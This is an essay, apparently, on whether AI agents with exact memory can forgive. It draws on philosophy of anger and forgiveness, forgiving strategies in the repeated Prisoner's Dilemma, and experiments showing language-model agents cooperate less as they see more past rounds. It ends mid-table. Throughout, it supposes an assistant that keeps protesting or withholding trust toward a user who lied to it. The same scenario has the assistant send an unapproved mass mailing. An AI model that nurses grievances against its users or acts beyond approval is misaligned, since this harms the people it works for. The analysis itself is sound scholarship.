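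A victim can learn without an apology that the wrongdoer has changed his mind. Beglin (2021), in *Unconditional Forgiveness and Normative Condescension*, says that people typically forgive someone because he has come to appreciate that he did wrong, and that they may find this out by watching him or from a mutual friend. For example, the manager might forward the assistant a message in which the user admits the lie and says he is ashamed of it.

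Shargel (2026), in *An Enactive Account of Anger and Forgiveness*, asks for more. He thinks that an emotion is fitting if it prepares someone to act effectively in a relevant way, and that a wrongdoer who wants forgiveness must show that he will be trustworthy in future. On this view, repairing the harm is neither necessary nor enough. The apology would not settle the matter either, but a run of honest answers about approvals might. An agent with exact records could count them all. Hieronymi would call this a test of trust. To accept an apology, she says, you have to believe that the wrongdoer does not now intend to do it again, but you need not believe that he never will. Her view seems to better describe how people treat, say, a relative who keeps breaking promises and is sincerely sorry each time. They often forgive him but stop relying on his promises.

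### Moral repair

Hieronymi thinks a wrongdoer cannot cancel the meaning of his act by himself, because other people understood the act too. Somebody has to ratify his change of heart, and the victim does this by accepting his apology. The victim also agrees to bear, without further protest, whatever damage he can't repair. The assistant could ratify a change of heart, but it is hard to say what damage it would bear. The customers received an offer nobody had approved, and the company has to honour it or explain itself to them.

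Hieronymi suggests that a victim might even be able to forgive a wrongdoer who never apologises if others condemn the act strongly enough, since their condemnation would mark it as a wrong without her resentment. Margaret Urban Walker's book *Moral Repair* (2006) is about this wider work of responding to wrongs. She argues that people can deal with each other on moral terms only if they have some confidence in shared standards, trust each other to respond to those standards and hope that this trust is not misplaced. A wrong can damage that confidence, trust and hope in bystanders as well as in the victim.

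She describes moral repair, the process of restoring them, as a set of tasks. People have to place responsibility on the wrongdoer and anyone who shares it, acknowledge and address the harm to the victim, and reassert the standard that the wrongdoer broke. They also have to restore trust in such standards, and give people grounds to hope that those in charge of upholding them deserve that trust. Finally, where possible, they have to put the wrongdoer and the victim back into a tolerable moral relationship. In the assistant's case, the manager might make the user write to the customers himself. The company might restate its rule on approvals and ask why it let an assistant send a mass mailing on one employee's word.

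The transcript would help with the earlier tasks because it settles who said what. It would do little to restore trust, which depends on how people behave afterwards. The assistant's forgiveness would not complete the process, and could come before the end of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Walker among those who think a victim can forgive someone and still punish him, but cannot keep openly blaming or shaming him. On this view, the company could suspend the user's access for a month while the assistant stopped bringing the matter up.

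Even after everyone had done everything on Walker's list, the user would still have lied, and if Callard is right, that would still be a reason for anger. But the assistant would have nothing left to ask of him, so any anger would look much less like protest than it did at the start.

### Anger and grief that run their course

An apology may never come, for example if the user leaves the company without admitting to anything. Grief can help us see what might end the anger then, because in grief there is often nobody to apologise and no possible repair.

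Berislav Marušić raises the problem in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018). People grieve because someone they love has died. The death is just as much a fact two years later, yet it seems right for them to grieve less by then. Recovering may well be healthy, but that can't explain why the death now calls for less grief, because they were never grieving for the sake of their health. Marušić concludes that the puzzle has no solution. It is fitting for grief to diminish, but nobody can point to a reason that explains why. Dan Moller goes further, holding that recovery is never fitting while we still love the person who died.

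Marušić's view creates a problem for the assistant. A person the user had lied to would grow less angry over the years, and this might be quite right even if she could give no reason for it. The assistant's response lessens only if something gives it a reason to, and on Marušić's view there is none.

Na'aman thinks the puzzle rests on the mistaken assumption that a reason must last as long as the fact behind it. Whether a fact is a reason can depend on background conditions, which can change while the fact does not. You might admire a great artist for her work. If you then married her, you could fittingly be proud of it as well, though the work would be the same. Na'aman argues that how long someone has already had an emotion can be such a condition. Philosophers usually ask whether an emotion has the right object and intensity, and he adds that it should last the right length of time. It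 may be fitting to spend a moment regretting spilled milk, but not all day. He calls such emotions rationally self-consuming, because they become less fitting the longer they last. The wrong remains the only reason for whatever resentment is left, but it now calls for less resentment because the victim has already resented it for so long.

Na'aman argues that grief stops being fitting because the person has been through it, not just because time has passed. In one example, a woman learns of a friend's death from a letter that arrives long afterwards. Her grief may fittingly last until a later date than if she had heard at once, because she is only starting to grieve.

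The assistant is like the reader of the letter, except that it may open the same letter many times, because it reads the lie afresh each time it retrieves it. Na'aman says that it can be fitting for a joke to amuse you the first time but not the eleventh, but this depends on your having heard it the other ten times. An assistant with no record of its earlier responses is always in the position of someone hearing the joke for the first time.

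A developer could have the assistant keep a log of when it objected to the lie and how the user replied. In the fifth month, the assistant could then read that it had already protested nine times and reasonably conclude that a tenth protest would be excessive. This is perhaps the nearest an agent can come to what Na'aman describes. But his account concerns a victim whose resentment has run its course, and the assistant would only have read about its past behaviour and may never have resented the lie.

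Na'aman does not present this as an alternative to apology. Even if resentment should diminish only after the wrongdoer asks for forgiveness, he says, its natural course explains why it is unfitting to ask too soon, and why a victim who still refuses after a very long time can seem unfittingly resentful. If the user had apologised a minute after his lie, a human colleague might have told him to give her time to be angry first, but the assistant would not need that time.

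### Forgiving by decision

Hieronymi, Beglin and Shargel all look for a change in the wrongdoer, while Na'aman looks to the victim's history since the wrong. Other philosophers think a victim can forgive even if nothing has happened since then, simply by deciding to or by looking at the wrongdoer differently.

Lucy Allais describes forgiveness as coming to see the wrongdoer as better than his wrong act suggests. The victim dwells less on the wrong he did her and more on his being a rational agent who deserves respect and can change. She need not form any new belief about him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allais allows that the victim might still judge him a bad person overall.

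Because its records are complete, the assistant can attend to every honest request the user made over five months as well as to the lie. But software that retrieves records by similarity would bring up the lie with each new mailing and leave out the two hundred invoices he handled without incident, giving the assistant a true but very unfair picture of him. A developer who wanted the assistant to see the user as Allais recommends would have to make it retrieve a representative selection of his conduct. That would make the new view possible but wouldn't guarantee that the assistant adopted it.

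In *Anger Management*, an essay in The Point, Callard objects to looking away because sometimes only angry people can grasp how serious an injustice is, since they are willing to set everything else aside and attend to it. But she also argues that the more perfectly someone attends to a wrong she has suffered, the less sensitive she becomes to the wrongs she is about to commit in response. Neither the angry person nor the calm one sees the whole of justice. If something similar is true of language models, it would be unwise to have the assistant decide how to treat the user when its context window contains only the lie.

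Hannah Arendt gives forgiveness a larger role in *The Human Condition* (1958). Like Callard, she begins from the fact that nobody can undo what they have done. Actions also have consequences that the person acting could not foresee or control. Arendt argues that if nobody ever released us from them, we would remain the victims of a single deed for ever, and our capacity to act would be more or less confined to it. Forgiveness is her remedy for this irreversibility. Revenge is a predictable reaction to the original act and prolongs its consequences. Forgiveness also responds to the act, but unpredictably, and it frees both people to do something new. We forgive what someone did for the sake of who he is, and we depend on others for this because nobody can forgive himself in this way.

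Arendt's account fits the assistant's case only in part. She is thinking mainly of people who did not know what they were doing, and she excludes deliberate evil. The user knew he was lying, though it would be absurd to call his lie evil. And if a developer had instructed the assistant to forgive everyone, its forgiveness would be as predictable as revenge. Still, her account does not require the reason for anger to expire or the memory of the act to weaken. Neither does Warmke's model, in which the victim gives up what the wrongdoer owes her. Someone could accept Callard's whole argument and still forgive in either of these ways, knowing that she had a reason to be angry and would not act on it.

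### Taking forgiveness back

A victim who can forgive by decision may also be able to change her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers conclude that she never forgave if strong resentment soon comes back and persists, although most would overlook a twinge years later. Geoffrey Scarre and Monique Wonderly think that in certain circumstances she can take back genuine forgiveness. If they are right, renewed resentment does not always show that she had failed to forgive.

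A person who wants to renew a grievance after ten years usually has to work herself up to it, because most of her anger has gone. An agent with an exact record doesn't have to, because it can retrieve the transcript and find the case against the user as strong as it was on the first day. This raises the question of what could make an agent's forgiveness last.

It would help if the assistant treated its forgiveness as a promise to the user. It would then keep to its forgiveness for the same reason anyone keeps a promise, however bad the lie looked on a later reading. Warmke holds that a victim who forgives someone and then goes back to blaming them wrongs them. Arendt pairs forgiving, which she regards as the remedy for the irreversibility of the past, with promising, the remedy for the unpredictability of the future.

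However, an unconditional promise would be too rigid. Suppose the assistant learns that the user told a colleague he had apologised only to get his access back. On Hieronymi's account, he never withdrew the claim that one may lie to the assistant when it is convenient, so the assistant again has something to protest against. In protesting, it would be correcting its mistake about the apology. If the user was sincere but lied again a year later, that would be a second wrong, which the assistant could forgive or not. The second lie might make the assistant doubt the first apology, but it would not prove the apology insincere, since a person can be sincerely sorry and still repeat the wrong.

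It seems reasonable, then, that new facts can reopen the matter but rereading the transcript cannot. The premise about lasting reasons, which made forgiveness look difficult, supports this. It will always be true that the user lied and that he later apologised. If reasons last as long as the facts that provide them, whatever reason the apology gave the assistant to drop its protest will last as long as its reason to be angry. Callard would deny that an apology can make anger unfitting, but she thinks acknowledgement can permit a victim to stop caring about the wrong, and by the same reasoning that permission should not expire either. An exact record even has an advantage here, because people can remember an insult and forget the apology.

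Exact memory affects Hieronymi's reply to Callard the least, because that reply relies on a later event and not on anything fading. It may even help Shargel's, since the record would include the wrongdoer's later conduct. Allais, Arendt and Warmke describe ways of forgiving that an agent could adopt without forgetting anything, provided it can keep to them from one session to the next, but they don't remove Callard's reason for anger. Na'aman's reply may be the best account of why human anger should end, but it is the hardest to apply to an agent that has never been angry. If the user leaves without apologising and nobody else condemns what he did, the assistant can still decide to let the matter go, but it can't rely on the passage of time to resolve it.

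## Forgiving strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent whose response to a wrong does not fade needs another way to decide when to forgive. Game theorists have studied rules for this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to help or exploit each other. The players may be people, companies or programs, and forgiveness refers only to their behavior, since the theory includes no assumptions about their feelings.

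Suppose Ann and Ben check each other's work every Friday. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to check carefully (cooperate) or skip the check (defect). If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, the reward R. If both defect, they get 1 point each, the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points, the temptation T, and the other gets 0, the sucker's payoff S. In any single week, Ann does better by defecting, because she gets 5 points instead of 3 if Ben cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true of Ben, but if both defect, they each get 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. If the arrangement has no fixed end, cooperating can earn Ann more points overall, because Ben can respond to a defection this Friday by defecting next Friday.

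But people make mistakes. One Friday Ann gets the date wrong and misses the check. Ben sees only that she didn't do it. What happens next depends on the strategy they use.

### One accidental defection

A player using grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. If Ann and Ben both play this way and Ann defects once by mistake, she gets 5 points that week and Ben gets 0 instead of 3. From the following Friday they both defect, and each gets 1 point a week instead of 3 for as long as they work together.

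Under tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. On the Friday after the mistake, Ben copies Ann's defection while she copies his cooperation. They swap moves each week after that, alternating between 5 points and 0, for an average of 2.5, until one of them makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, they return to full cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation. When mistakes are rare and equally likely on either side, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. The long-run average is then (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a week, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

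In generous tit-for-tat, Ben copies Ann's last move, except that after she defects he still cooperates with probability q. A high q ends quarrels quickly, but if it is too high, Ann can profit by defecting on purpose. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that against someone who responds only to your last n moves, some best reply depends only on your own last n moves and involves no chance. Ben responds only to Ann's last move, so to find the limit on q, it is enough to check whether she can gain by always defecting or by alternating between defection and cooperation.

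If Ann always defects, she gets T when Ben lets it pass and P when he doesn't, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than the R she would get by cooperating as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

If she alternates, she gets T whenever she defects, because Ben is responding to her cooperation the week before. When she cooperates, she gets R if he lets her last defection pass and S if he doesn't. Her total over two weeks is T + qR + (1 − q)S, which is no better than 2R as long as

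q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Ben has to satisfy both conditions, so the highest forgiveness probability he can afford is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

At this value, Ann gains 2 points at once by deliberately defecting. If she then goes back to cooperating, she has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points the next week, so on average she breaks even.

Suppose both play this way and Ann makes her mistake. Ben retaliates with probability 2/3. If he does, Ann retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on until one of them lets it pass. The expected number of defections, counting the original mistake, is 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3.

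Win-stay, lose-shift has no random element. A player cooperates if both made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. After her mistake, Ann has 5 points and repeats the move that earned them, while Ben has 0 and switches to defection. The next week they get 1 point each, so both switch, and cooperation resumes the week after. Ann's second defection does not show contrition. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) points out that she would have kept exploiting Ben if he had kept cooperating. The strategy also relies on both players moving at once. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative strategy that looks back only one round involves some chance. An AI assistant and its user take turns, so a rule more like generous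 tit-for-tat may suit them better.

Contrite tit-for-tat requires a player who defects by mistake to accept one retaliation without responding to it. If Ann misses a check, Ben skips one in return, and then both cooperate again. This is the closest these games come to an apology, although Ann can only accept the penalty and cannot say she is sorry. The strategy works only if both players agree about who defected first. If Ben wrongly believes that Ann missed a check, she will see his retaliation as the first offence, and each may keep punishing the other for starting it. A record that both could consult would show who defected first.

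The pair gets 6 points between them in a week when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. Two defections in the same week therefore lose them four times as many points as one.

| Strategy of both players | Defections, counting the mistake | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | No end | 1 in the first week, then 4 every week |
| Tit-for-tat | One a week until the next mistake | 1 every week until the next mistake |
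| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |

### How little memory a grudge needs

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), note that grim trigger has only two states even though its memory is arbitrarily long. A player needs to store only one bit, whether anybody has ever defected, and that bit never resets. Ben could forget who missed a check, when and why, and still refuse to cooperate for the rest of his career. Similarly, an AI agent could delete the transcript of a user's lie, along with everything in it that might count in his favour, and keep the grudge as a note not to trust him.

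Tit-for-tat also needs only one bit, the other player's last move, but the player replaces it every round. Generous tit-for-tat uses the same bit and a way to choose at random. The most unforgiving of these strategies therefore needs no more memory than the forgiving ones. An agent with an exact record of every Friday could play any of them, because the record contains all the information they use. Whether an agent using these strategies forgives depends on its rule for responding to the record, not on the memory that holds it.

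The calculation of q also shows where protection ends and something like a grudge begins. With these payoffs, Ben can make exploitation unprofitable by retaliating against two defections in three. If he retaliates against all of them he is harsher than protection requires, and if he never cooperates again he is very much harsher. (This assumes that the payoffs are known and that both players care about their average over a long future, which is a lot to assume about an office.)

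A player needs more memory to distinguish a careless partner from an exploitative one. Suppose Ann accidentally misses one check in eight, while another colleague, Carl, deliberately skips one in four. A single missed check is only twice as likely to come from Carl as from Ann, so it is weak evidence of exploitation. After 80 Fridays, Ann will have missed about 10 and Carl about 20, and someone who had kept count could usually tell which of them he was working with. Even a short record helps a little. A player using tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so an isolated mistake does no harm. But a partner who defects every other week is never punished, and a player has to look back further to catch him.

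Letting old offences lapse also requires memory. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that a player who counts how often the other cooperated in the last ten rounds must also remember the order of those ten moves, or she won't know which one to drop after the next round. Similarly, an agent told to disregard anything more than a year old must keep a record of when things happened.

*Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* observes that generous tit-for-tat succeeds only if players remember their partners' past actions correctly, and that people who deal with each other in several settings often confuse what happened in one with what happened in another. An agent with exact records would avoid some of the quarrels this confusion causes.

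### Models in which longer memory helps

A longer memory makes more discriminating strategies possible, but players may not adopt them, or may use the extra information to punish more. Hilbe and colleagues looked for strategies whose users keep cooperating with each other, return to cooperation after an error, and retaliate when exploited. They proved that these requirements lead to strategies they call all-or-none, in which a player cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, either everybody cooperated or nobody did. With k = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, a defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes.

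They mostly used a version of the game in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other gains b. A player who defects once saves c, then loses b − c in each of k rounds of punishment. This deters defection if k(b − c) is at least c, that is, if b/c is at least (k + 1)/k. One round of memory therefore suffices when b is at least twice c. With two rounds, cooperation can survive when b is only one and a half times c.

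The researchers checked for missed alternatives by testing all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, with an error rate of 1%. Eleven were both stable and fully cooperative, and all of these were versions of the all-or-none rule, sometimes with a delay before the punishment. In simulations of 100 players who copied successful strategies, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5 if players could remember two rounds. Players who remembered one round needed a ratio above 2 to cooperate much.

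Longer memory helped these players because it let them punish for longer; it did not make them gentler. Pairs using the two-round punishment cooperated slightly less, about 95% of the time compared with 97% for the one-round version, because each error took longer to put right. Generous players with a one-round memory can deter defectors just as well, according to Hilbe and colleagues, but unconditional cooperators do equally well among them and can become common. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

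The order of events mattered. When Hilbe and colleagues let players remember only how often each had cooperated, and not when, longer memory stopped producing substantially more cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues found some benefit from longer memory even for players who only counted, but a larger one for players who knew the exact sequence. This is a reason to be careful with summaries, because an agent that has recorded only that a user broke three promises can't tell whether he broke them all in his first week and has kept every one since.

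Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out how forgiving players can safely be if they consider only how many times the other player recently defected. Each defection in the other player's last n moves must reduce the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. If the benefit is twice the cost and players look back ten rounds, each defection reduces the probability by 5 percentage points. Someone who has missed two checks in the last ten weeks then receives cooperation at most 90% of the time, and each lapse stops counting after ten weeks. An agent could follow this rule and still keep a complete record of earlier years, since the rule uses only the last ten weeks. In the simulations with a two-round memory, successful players also tended to treat a defection in the last round more severely than one in the round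 before, although the conditions for stability also allow the reverse. An agent with perfect memory can therefore follow a rule that has an effect something like fading anger.

Memory is less helpful in other models. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) models a network of players who learn from their neighbours' experience as well as their own. Societies with very limited memory cooperate more. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022), players with more complex strategies faced players with simpler ones. The complex strategies often lost, although everybody did best if everybody used them.

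### What people do when mistakes are possible

Fudenberg and colleagues tested how people deal with mistakes. In 2009 and 2010, 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average, and players then moved on to a new partner. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew this, and knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. The ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 1.5, at which rational players would never cooperate, to 4.

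Many players tolerated a first defection. At the highest ratio, when the computer reversed one move in eight, 66% of players whose partner had just defected after cooperating until then continued to cooperate. The figure was 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen and 42% when it reversed none. The researchers call this leniency, and use "forgiveness" to mean returning to cooperation after retaliating. Forgiveness was also more common with errors. Among players who could have forgiven in the next round, 32% did so when one move in eight was reversed and 47% when one in sixteen was, compared with 19% when none were.

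The researchers then estimated which of 20 strategies people were using. In the games with errors, about two-thirds of people used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with roughly a quarter in games without errors. Few played tit-for-tat, and nobody seemed to play win-stay, lose-shift. The researchers also found no sign of players who used tit-for-tat but sometimes forgot what had happened, so lapses of memory don't explain why people forgave.

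In simulations based on the mix of strategies that participants used, at the highest ratio of benefit to cost, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points a game, tit-for-tat 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. This is the basis for the claim that it pays to be slow to anger and fast to forgive. The evidence for being slow to anger is stronger than the evidence for being fast to forgive. When the benefit was only twice the cost, the best strategy anybody used was a lenient version of grim trigger, in which a player stops cooperating for good after two bad rounds in a row. At the higher ratios, forgiving strategies beat the lenient but unforgiving ones only slightly. That may be because the games were so short. A player who refuses to forgive in round five of eight gives up very little, whereas Ann and Ben might have years of Fridays ahead of them.

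FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists one replication of the study, a successful 2016 attempt by Camerer and colleagues.

Leniency of this kind is not always forgiveness in the philosophers' sense. Many participants said they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection because they assumed it was an error. They were excusing the partner, or waiting to see whether there was anything to forgive. An agent with exact records might often be in the same position, because even a perfect record of what somebody did may not show whether they meant to do it.

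### An experiment on how much history to show

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, varied how much of the past people could take into account. The 368 students, at Beijing Normal University, played in groups of eight for at least 150 rounds. The researchers made personal memory useless by giving each player a new anonymous partner from the group in each round, and they supplied a record instead. Depending on the session, the screen showed what the two partners had done in their last one, two, three or four encounters, or showed no past encounters. An AI agent that relies on retrieval is in much the same position because it depends on the records it is shown.

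Cooperation fell to about 10% when players saw no history. With any history, it eventually rose above 50%, and it was highest, at about 60%, when players saw two past encounters. The difference between two encounters and four was statistically significant, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between two and either one or three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that four is too many than that two is ideal.

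Players who saw only mutual cooperation were less likely to defect when the record was longer. But players who saw only mutual defection were more likely to try cooperating again if they could see one past encounter than if they could see two or more. Players also gave more weight to a partner's defections than to the partner's cooperation.

Ma and colleagues combined these effects in a formula for players who cooperate depending on their partner's record. If a partner has cooperated in n of the L visible encounters, the probability of cooperating with him is

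(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where α and σ are constants fitted to the data (about 0.10 and 0.30). The first factor represents the weight of bad memories, and the second the stability of good relationships. Take a partner who has cooperated exactly half the time. The formula gives him an 80% chance of cooperation when two encounters are visible and 76% when four are, because the same proportion of defections counts for more in a longer record. The predictions match the average cooperation in the sessions well, but the researchers chose two constants to fit a handful of averages, so the match is not strong support for the explanation.

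*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models and cites the Beijing experiment as showing that people with long memories succumb to grudges. The data don't establish this, because nobody asked the students what they felt, and a student who keeps defecting against someone with four recorded defections may be protecting himself rather than holding a grudge.

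The results from Harvard and Beijing are compatible. In the Harvard games a defection might have been an accident, so players had a use for a longer history. Ma and colleagues did not reverse anyone's moves, so a defection was nearly always deliberate, and a longer list of them gave players less reason to try cooperating again. In the mathematical models, successful strategies spread over millions of trials, whereas the students in both experiments had to decide on the spot what a partner's record meant. More history can help players who have a good rule for using it, but players without one may just count the defections.

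### Whether cooperation for gain is forgiveness

One objection is that none of this is forgiveness. If Ben goes back to checking Ann's work because he wants his 3 points a week, he has made a sensible business decision, but he need not have changed his mind about her. On Hieronymi's account he has not forgiven her, because his reason has nothing to do with whether she has disowned what she did. Generous tit-for-tat is even further from forgiveness, because a player using it lets defections pass at random.

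Fudenberg and colleagues found evidence for the objection. After the main games, participants divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave more away were no more likely to have been lenient in the games, and not consistently more likely to have been forgiving. The researchers conclude that leniency and forgiveness were mainly strategic.

Announcing the last round could test the motive. If Ben knows that next Friday is the last, he gains nothing by cooperating, and a player interested only in points will skip the check. Someone who had really forgiven Ann would have no new reason to let her down. An agent that treats a user well only while it expects to deal with him again would fail this test.

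The reply is that a return to cooperation gives victims much of what they want from forgiveness. They often want the harm to stop, some protection against a repeat, and an end to a quarrel that is hurting them as much as it hurts the other person. A good strategy provides all of this. Following it doesn't amount to condoning the wrong, since Ben still retaliates against most defections and Ann can't profit from them. This may be enough for a company whose assistant must keep working with a user who once lied to it.

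In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a victim who wanted the wrongdoer to admit what he did would not be satisfied, because players can only cooperate or defect.

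## Language-model agents that cooperate less the more they remember

Language models can also play these games, and an experimenter can control exactly how many past rounds they see. A person who promises to consider only the last two rounds may still remember earlier ones, but a model has no access to rounds left out of its context window. Researchers can therefore lengthen the record, keep everything else the same, and test whether an agent treats its partner worse.

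GPT-4 looked very unforgiving in an early experiment. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent that defected once and cooperated in every later round, and it never cooperated with that agent again. A player using grim trigger would do the same, but it isn't clear that GPT-4 was punishing the other agent. Akata and colleagues point out that defecting can be the most profitable choice for a player who knows how many rounds there are, or who knows that the other will always cooperate. According to Liu and colleagues, games in this early research typically lasted ten rounds or fewer, so GPT-4 withheld cooperation for only a handful of rounds. GPT-4 is also several generations old by now.

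### Seven models and up to 80 rounds of history

In May 2026 Liu and colleagues reported a much longer test. They used seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Google, Mistral and Alibaba. In each run, two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave the rules, stated a 99% chance of another round with the same opponents, and instructed the model to maximise its own points in the long run. It then listed recent rounds, with each player's move and the points earned. The model reasoned in writing and then chose a move.

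The researchers showed the models either no past rounds or the last 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. They ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

One of the four games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players has one point to keep or contribute. The contributions grow by half and the players share them equally, so everybody gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does, but each player does better by keeping its own. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does, but if the partner keeps the returns on a full investment, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and only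 5 counts as cooperating. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 points more and the other loses 2.

Most of the models mostly defected when they saw no history, but seeing a round or two was usually enough to get them cooperating. After that, in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds, which Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B (a model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights) cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the Trust Game, cooperation by Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its average score fell from 8.59 points a round to 5.19. A model's response to a long record also depends a good deal on the game. The larger GPT-OSS-120B never defected in the Prisoner's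 Dilemma if it could see at least one past round, but in the Trust Game its cooperation fell from 92.7% to 7.3%.

The researchers classified the other ten combinations as keeping cooperation at 95% or more, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped to 90.2% in the Trust Game when it saw ten rounds, then recovered with longer histories. Some of the 18 declines are less serious than the word "curse" suggests. Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 37.8% to 34.8% in the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen's cooperation fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but it still averaged 3.97 points a round, which is possible only if the two copies nearly always both named 4, the second-best outcome.

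In the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time on average across three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Cooperation rates must have differed greatly between runs, so the average describes none of them well, and three runs are not many when results vary this much.

### How one defection can last for hundreds of rounds

Suppose two agents are cooperating and one defects in round 10. If they see only the last two rounds, the defection is out of view by round 13. If they see the last 80, it stays in view through round 90. If the other agent retaliates in round 11, the retaliation also stays in view for 80 rounds, as does any reply to it. By the time the first defection disappears, there may be dozens of later ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a context window full of defections also makes another more likely because language models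 tend to continue the patterns in their text.

In round 3 of a Trust Game, a copy of Gemma that could see two rounds noted in its written reasoning that its partner had just defected. It switched to cooperating anyway, reasoning that this would disrupt the pattern and might get the partner to cooperate. In round 256 of another game, a copy that could see 80 rounds noted that its partner kept defecting and decided to keep defecting too, for a steady 4 points. "No change in strategy is warranted", it wrote. The partner, also a copy of Gemma, may well have reached the same conclusion about it.

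GPT-OSS-20B got stuck in a similar way in the Public Goods Game. With 20 rounds visible, it decided to contribute only after both of the others had contributed in the same round. If all three copies adopt that rule, none of them will contribute first. By round 500 with 80 rounds visible, it had stopped giving reasons and just repeated the last line of the list of rounds before choosing the same move again.

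This behavior doesn't seem to be a grudge, since an agent whose partner has just defected for the eightieth time in a row has good reason to protect itself. But both agents are protecting themselves from each other, and neither tries the one cooperative move, as a person tired of a feud might, that could show whether the protection is still necessary.

Word counts also suggest that the longer record did not make the models more vindictive. Liu and colleagues counted suspicious words, such as "betray", "punish" and "suspicious", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive", in the models' reasoning. Suspicious words were about as common with 80 rounds visible as with two, while cooperative words became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. These measures are crude, since "I cannot trust Player 2" adds to the cooperative count. Agents that have stopped cooperating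 also have less cooperation to write about, so the change in vocabulary may be a result of the breakdown rather than its cause.

### Long memories paired with short ones

To see which side was responsible, Liu and colleagues had an agent that saw two rounds of history (the "forgiver") play one that saw 80 (the "grudge-holder"). In the Trust Game, the forgiver cooperated more in all five models. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout-17B, where the forgiver cooperated 32.3% of the time and the grudge-holder 4.2%, and smallest for Mistral-7B, at 40.7% and 30.5%. The two players in this game have different incentives, though, which could explain some of the gap unless the agents took turns in each role.

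The Public Goods Game gives a cleaner comparison because every player faces the same payoffs. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, the short-memory copy contributed 37.7% of the time and the long-memory copies 5.0%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral, 5 for Gemma and almost zero for the two Llama models.

Groups of GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral agents contributed less after a long-memory member replaced a short-memory one, which fits the researchers' conclusion that even a single agent with a long memory spreads distrust through the group. In Llama-4-Scout groups, however, the contribution rate rose from 82.6% with three short-memory members to 88.7% with one long-memory member and 90.1% with two. It fell only when all three had long memories, to an average of 45.8%, with large differences between runs.

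The names "forgiver" and "grudge-holder" are also misleading. An agent that cannot see a defection from twenty rounds ago has not forgiven it, any more than L'Hote's amnesiac has forgiven her attacker. It may deserve some credit for functional forgiveness when it cooperates after a defection it can still see, as Gemma did in round 3. A long-memory agent that keeps its point while another player contributes may be bearing a grudge, but it may equally be taking advantage of that player. Keeping the point always scores higher in the current round, and the record of moves is the same either way.

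### Replacing the record with an invented one

To test whether a long list of rounds confuses a model regardless of what the list contains, Liu and colleagues kept the list at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. If length were the problem, this change would not increase cooperation.

It helped a great deal. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

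| Model | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented rounds, then the last 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
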